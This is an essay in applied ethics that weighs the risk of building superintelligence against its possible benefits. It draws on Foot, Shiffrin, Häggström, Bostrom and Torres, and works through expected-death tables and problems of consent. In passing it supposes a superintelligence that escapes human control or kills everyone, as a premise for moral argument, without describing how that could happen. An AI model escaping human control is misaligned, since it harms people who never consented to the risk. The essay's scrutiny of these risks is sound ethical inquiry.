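Foot's sixth patient is certain to die, while most people whom AI endangers would probably survive. So suppose the doctors can seal his door, but the seal may fail. The verdicts below are what most people would probably think, not survey results.

| Chance that the fumes kill him | Expected deaths if the doctors make the gas | Expected deaths if they don't | May they make it? |
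|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 | 5 | No |
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 5 | Probably not |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 5 | Probably, if there is no safer way |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 5 | Yes |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 5 | Yes |

The verdict changes somewhere between 1 in 2 and 1 in 100. The number of lives saved doesn't explain this, because the gas saves a net four lives in the first row and almost five in the last. The change has more to do with what the doctors could tell the sixth patient. They would have to tell him in the first row that they are going to kill him, but at 1 in 100 they can say that he will very likely be fine.

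Governments routinely accept small risks of this kind. Foot herself thought it acceptable to raise the level of education even if more suicides were statistically likely to result. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, roughly one in 8,600 of the population, so the average American faces a one-in-a-million risk of dying this way about every three days. Yet hardly anyone thinks a nurse who drives carefully to work wrongs the pedestrians she passes.

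Part of the reason is that the pedestrians gain from the same system, since they drive too or rely on ambulances and delivery vans. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, has proposed that we may expose a person to a risk if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers meet this condition reasonably well, but AI developers may not, because a few companies would impose the risk on billions of people who impose nothing similar on them. The developers would come closer to meeting it if those people could count on a share of the benefits.

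In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) calculates that an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would kill 8,000 people on average. He thinks this is a lot of deaths for one product, but he is also wary of multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. He reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own limit, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

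He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's separately to each new model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them. The risks may not be independent, since a long run of harmless releases is some evidence that the next will be harmless. Still, a limit makes sense only if it covers all the releases together.

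Häggström begins his paper by imagining you in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives. A bridge starts to open ahead, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing all four of you. Nobody sane would accept. But suppose one of your relatives is having a heart attack, and reaching the hospital five minutes sooner would raise her chance of survival by ten percentage points. On average, the jump would now cause 0.04 deaths and prevent about 0.1, and many families would tell the driver to go. The example is therefore a good argument against taking a 1% risk for convenience, but not against taking it to save lives.

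### Gold from the sky

In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued that the kind of benefit matters as well as its size. She imagined a rich man who wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island. They are already comfortably off, and he cannot contact them. So he flies over and drops cubes of gold worth $5 million each, taking care to avoid people. Most of the islanders are delighted, but one cube breaks a man's arm.

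The injured man can keep the gold, so he may well be better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks the rich man has still wronged him. She compares this with a rescuer who breaks an unconscious man's arm because that is the only way to save his life. The rescuer needs no permission, because he is sparing the man a greater harm. But it would be wrong to break the man's arm to give him a better memory, even if most people would think a better memory was worth it. Shiffrin calls such gifts "pure benefits" and thinks they can't ordinarily justify harming someone who hasn't agreed.

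If she is right, cures could justify AI's risks much more easily than higher profits could. A drug that saves Ana spares her a harm. A cheaper way to produce advertisements is a pure benefit, so it can't justify seriously endangering people without their consent.

Shiffrin's distinction can't apply to every risk, however small. A van delivering birthday flowers brings people a pure benefit, but it might run somebody over. As with the gas, the objection must weaken when the chance of harm is low enough.

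It is also hard to apply to the largest benefit Bostrom has in mind, a life of many centuries. He regards ageing as a fatal condition, so stopping it would be a rescue. Someone else might think that a healthy man who can expect to reach ninety doesn't need rescue, and that another thousand years would be more like the gold. Bostrom seems right that death at ninety still harms a man who wants to go on living. But most of us plan our lives around that harm, and it isn't obvious that we may endanger a ten-year-old to spare the man from it.

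### Surgery on everyone at once

Bostrom compares humanity with a patient who has severe heart disease. The patient can expect to live several more months without bypass surgery. Surgery carries a much higher risk of dying that day, but he will probably gain many healthy years if he survives. Whether he should have the operation, and when, depends on his attitude to risk, how much better he would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available. Bostrom thinks when to launch superintelligence depends on similar questions.

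Unlike humanity, the patient can decide for himself. A closer analogy is a surgeon whose operation will either cure everyone in a ward or kill them all. Some of the patients have days to live, others have a mild condition that won't kill them for fifty years, and several have refused the operation. Even if the surgeon were right that operating would raise the ward's average life expectancy, he would belong in prison for going ahead on that basis.

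He would also know far less about the risk than a real heart surgeon does. Planned bypass operations kill about two patients in a hundred. Surgeons know this from performing huge numbers of them, but no one has a comparable record for superintelligence.

But the patients with days to live haven't agreed to wait, either. The whole ward must either have the operation or wait, so somebody's refusal won't count. If every patient can veto the operation, the healthy ones decide for the dying, and if every patient can veto waiting, the reverse happens.

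Häggström, who takes consent very seriously, admits that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't fit AI. He rejects giving everyone a veto, but Hansson argues that anything less isn't really informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. Proposals to cool the planet by altering the atmosphere raise the same problem. Häggström instead proposes democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand well.

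Some surveys suggest how people might vote. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 43% said AI was more likely to harm than benefit them personally, and 24% said the reverse. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proven it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

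The Institute campaigns for a prohibition, and few people would object to the condition "proven safe" in a survey. Neither question included a trade-off, such as accepting a 1% risk of extinction in return for a cure for cancer ten years sooner. Häggström expects that most people would refuse such a trade, but that is only a guess, and people in a cancer ward might answer very differently. Both surveys covered only Americans, who are about 4% of the people at risk.

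Even a clear majority for launching wouldn't remove the minority's claims. Rights normally limit what majorities may do to people, and a vote by 60% of the ward doesn't make the operation harmless to the other 40%. A vote for delay wouldn't remove the claims of the dying either, since it doesn't give them any more time. But somebody has to make the decision, and a vote can give it more legitimacy than a meeting of company directors can.

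The two claims still differ. A company that decides to wait needs nobody's permission, just as a surgeon needs none to decline to operate, but a company that launches a superintelligence does something to people who haven't agreed to it. A government that enforces a delay is in between, because it overrides people who want the launch. Its case would be much weaker if the company could expose only willing people to the risk, but a superintelligence that escaped human control would also harm those who had voted against it.

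### Killing 97% or risking everyone

In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy even if the risk that it kills everyone is about 97%, because a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have left now. A footnote adds that the risk can also be read as the expected share of humanity that the launch would kill.

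An online critic responded to the footnote by imagining a machine that would certainly kill 97% of people and give everyone else 1,400 years of life. Average life expectancy would again be 42 years, so under the model the machine is exactly as good as the gamble, but hardly anyone would switch it on.

The objection resembles one John Rawls made against utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the most well-being overall. Rawls said that adding everyone's gains and losses together treats many people as if they were one. Ana may reasonably accept a bad year now in return for ten good ones later, but that doesn't show we may give her a bad year so that Luis can have ten good ones.

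Bostrom replied to the critic that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not when a launch is acceptable. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology continue, even if the results are equally good by some measures. A lottery would give everyone the same chances, but the outcomes would be extremely unequal, which some people think is bad in itself.

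These are fair replies, but accepting the first means granting that life expectancy can't settle whether a launch is permissible. The distinction between killing people and letting technology continue also does little to defend a company, because a company carries out its own launch rather than merely letting it happen.

The point about inequality is stronger, because in the gamble everyone lives or dies together, so nobody gains centuries of life through another person's death. The critic answered that the gamble is still worse for anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future, because the machine would leave about 250 million survivors who could have children, while the gamble would probably leave nobody.

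The problem remains at risks less extreme than 97%. Under Bostrom's timing model, launching can be optimal at a 32% risk, even though launching would then kill 2.7 billion people on average.

A 32% gamble need not be as bad as a massacre. A hospital may offer an operation with a 32% death rate to a hundred patients who would otherwise die, knowing that about 32 of them won't survive, but it may not kill 32 patients to cure the other 68. The number of deaths is the same, but the patients who have the operation all agreed to the risk and took it for their own sake. A launch is like the operation only to the extent that the people it endangers have also agreed to the risk and are taking it for their own sake.

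### Deaths that a delay can't undo

If a parliament delays AI for two years and then learns that there was never any danger, it can end the delay immediately, whereas nobody would be left to correct the mistake if a company launched a system that killed everyone. This difference is a good reason for caution while people still disagree about the danger and expect to learn more. The argument depends on somebody being able to end the delay, so it supports a halt with a review date better than a permanent ban.

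But the second chance belongs to humanity, not to Ana. If she dies in the twenty-third month of the delay, ending it in the twenty-fourth won't help her. Her death is as permanent as Luis's would be. If we compare only their two claims, irreversibility counts equally on both sides.

Extinction may still be worse than the deaths it involves. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of dying out from the absence of people afterwards. What Torres calls equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in dying out, while further-loss views hold that the absence of people is also bad. Derek Parfit held a further-loss view. He thought the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity is much smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everybody.

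Torres is sceptical that AI will cause our extinction, and also defends an equivalence view, on which killing everyone is exactly as bad as eight billion ordinary killings. If Parfit is right, killing everyone is far worse than that, but people who are never born can't make a *claim* about the extra loss.

Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) suggests how living people might have a claim of this kind. Suppose you knew that you would live a normal life, but that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks many of your activities would lose their point. A cancer researcher might see no reason to keep working, and parents would know that their children had only a few weeks left after them. People rely on others outliving them, and extinction would take that away too.

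That makes Luis's claim somewhat stronger than Ana's if the disaster that threatens him would kill everyone. If Ana dies, her friends and her work can outlast her. But the argument doesn't apply to a disaster that kills ten million people, which many people also count as an AI catastrophe.

### Safer ways to the same cure

If Foot's doctors could make the gas in an empty building across the road, they couldn't justify even a 1% risk to the sixth patient. People who endanger others for a good purpose need to show that they couldn't achieve it more safely. A developer should therefore pursue cures with as little danger as possible. Similarly, the Committee requires a state that restricts science to choose the least restrictive means, so a government should restrict AI no more than is needed to make it safe.

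In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues that society should stop short of AGI and superintelligence and build more limited tools instead. He thinks the danger comes mainly from systems that are highly intelligent, general and autonomous all at once. Tools that lack at least one of these properties could still do a great deal of useful work. Software that designs proteins, for example, can excel at that task and be unable to do anything else.

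One reply is that specialised tools are weaker, so they may produce less effective cures or produce them later. Amodei's forecast of a century of biological progress in ten years depends on AI that can run a whole research programme. If Ana has until 2033, and the safer route would produce her drug in 2036 instead of 2031, that route isn't an alternative for her. Specialised tools also carry risks, and Bostrom warns that they could spread the ability to make new biological weapons.

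Safer tools weaken some claims to AI's benefits more than others. They nearly remove the claim of a patient who can wait twenty years for a cure, if they will probably produce one by then. They weaken the claim far less when a patient needs a treatment that only the dangerous system could find in time.

Bostrom also considers what would happen if death rates fell before the launch to the level he expects afterwards. Waiting would then lead to few extra deaths, but with his middle assumptions about discounting, the best pause in his model becomes only moderately longer. He says it could be best to launch eventually even if people had stopped dying altogether, provided that life afterwards would be much better and that people discount the future. The reason to launch would then be to give people a better life sooner rather than to save lives. Shiffrin calls this kind of gain a pure benefit.

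### When the people at risk also stand to gain

The sixth patient in Foot's case does not benefit from the gas. Suppose he has the same disease as the other five and will die without the gas, but the fumes from making it have a 1% chance of killing him first. The doctors can then justify their decision to make it to him as well as to the others. The distinction between injuring and aiding hardly matters here, because the act that endangers him also gives him his only chance of living.

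His consent still matters. If he would rather die of his disease than risk the fumes, the doctors can't claim to be acting for his own good. They would have to say that the other five need the gas, as in Foot's original case. Alternatives matter as much as before, since he would prefer a safer gas.

Defenders of fast development often say that everyone alive would gain from AI, so nobody is in the position of Foot's sixth patient. But a gamble that is good for the average person can be bad for many individuals. Suppose that superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life if it went well, and that the only options are to launch it now or never.

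| Person | Years left without it | Years left if it goes well | Highest risk at which launching raises life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man of 85 | 5 | 25 | 80% |
| An average person | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| A girl of 10 | 70 | 90 | 22% |

A launch with a 30% risk would raise the average person's life expectancy from 40 years to 42. The old man's would rise from 5 years to 17.5, but the girl's would fall from 70 to 63. She would be in almost the same position as the patient in the next room, because others would gain from an act that makes her worse off. At a 10% risk, life expectancy would rise for all three.

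If superintelligence led to a treatment that added centuries to people's lives, even the girl would stand to gain from accepting a very high risk, as long as the treatment reached her. A poor farmer who would never get it doesn't have that reason to accept the risk. Neither does a woman who will die before any cure could arrive, though she also has fewer years to lose.

The objections about causing harm and about separate persons are therefore much weaker for people who expect to gain, but not for those who don't. The objections about consent and safer alternatives apply to everyone. The finality of extinction also matters even when everyone expects to gain, because a person can want a longer life and still care deeply about what happens after she dies.

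### Small risks, large risks and money

When the risk is very small, giving safety claims somewhat more weight makes little difference. An extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 amounts to 83,000 expected deaths. If AI could prevent 5% of deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 3.1 million more deaths. Even if the delay removed the risk completely, a safety claim would have to weigh 37 times as much as a benefit claim to justify the delay.

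When the risk is large, the weighting makes little difference for the opposite reason. If the risk is 10% and a year's delay would remove a tenth of it, the delay saves 83 million lives on average. That is more than the 62 million people who would die in a year, even if AI could have saved all of them. Someone who believes these numbers and gives both claims equal weight should therefore favour the delay, and giving safety more weight would only make her more confident.

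Between those cases, the weighting can decide whether a delay is justified. Suppose a one-year delay would cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, saving 8.3 million lives on average, and that AI would otherwise prevent every death that year. The delay is a mistake if all these deaths count equally, but it is justified if a death that AI causes counts as much as eight that it fails to prevent. Foot's case suggests that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, but no one has shown that it is eight times as bad.

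Economic benefits need a different comparison. They can be weighed against risks to life using the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation set at $13.2 million in 2023. By that standard, an AI product that exposed every American to a one-in-a-million risk of death would have to be worth about $13 to each of them, as many products easily would be.

The same arithmetic puts the price of a 1% risk at $132,000 a person, but that figure means very little because the Department's value comes from how people behave when the risks are tiny, such as the extra pay they want for a slightly more dangerous job. Someone who would take a one-in-a-million risk for $13 might refuse a 1-in-100 risk at any price. The risk would also fall on her children and everyone she knows, and a company wouldn't get their agreement by paying her.

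Shiffrin's view similarly implies that convenience and higher incomes for people who are already comfortable can justify the ordinary small risks of a new technology, but not a serious risk of death to people who haven't accepted it. Extra income can rescue a family that can't afford food or a doctor, but a developer who appeals to such families' claims would need to show that the money would reach them.
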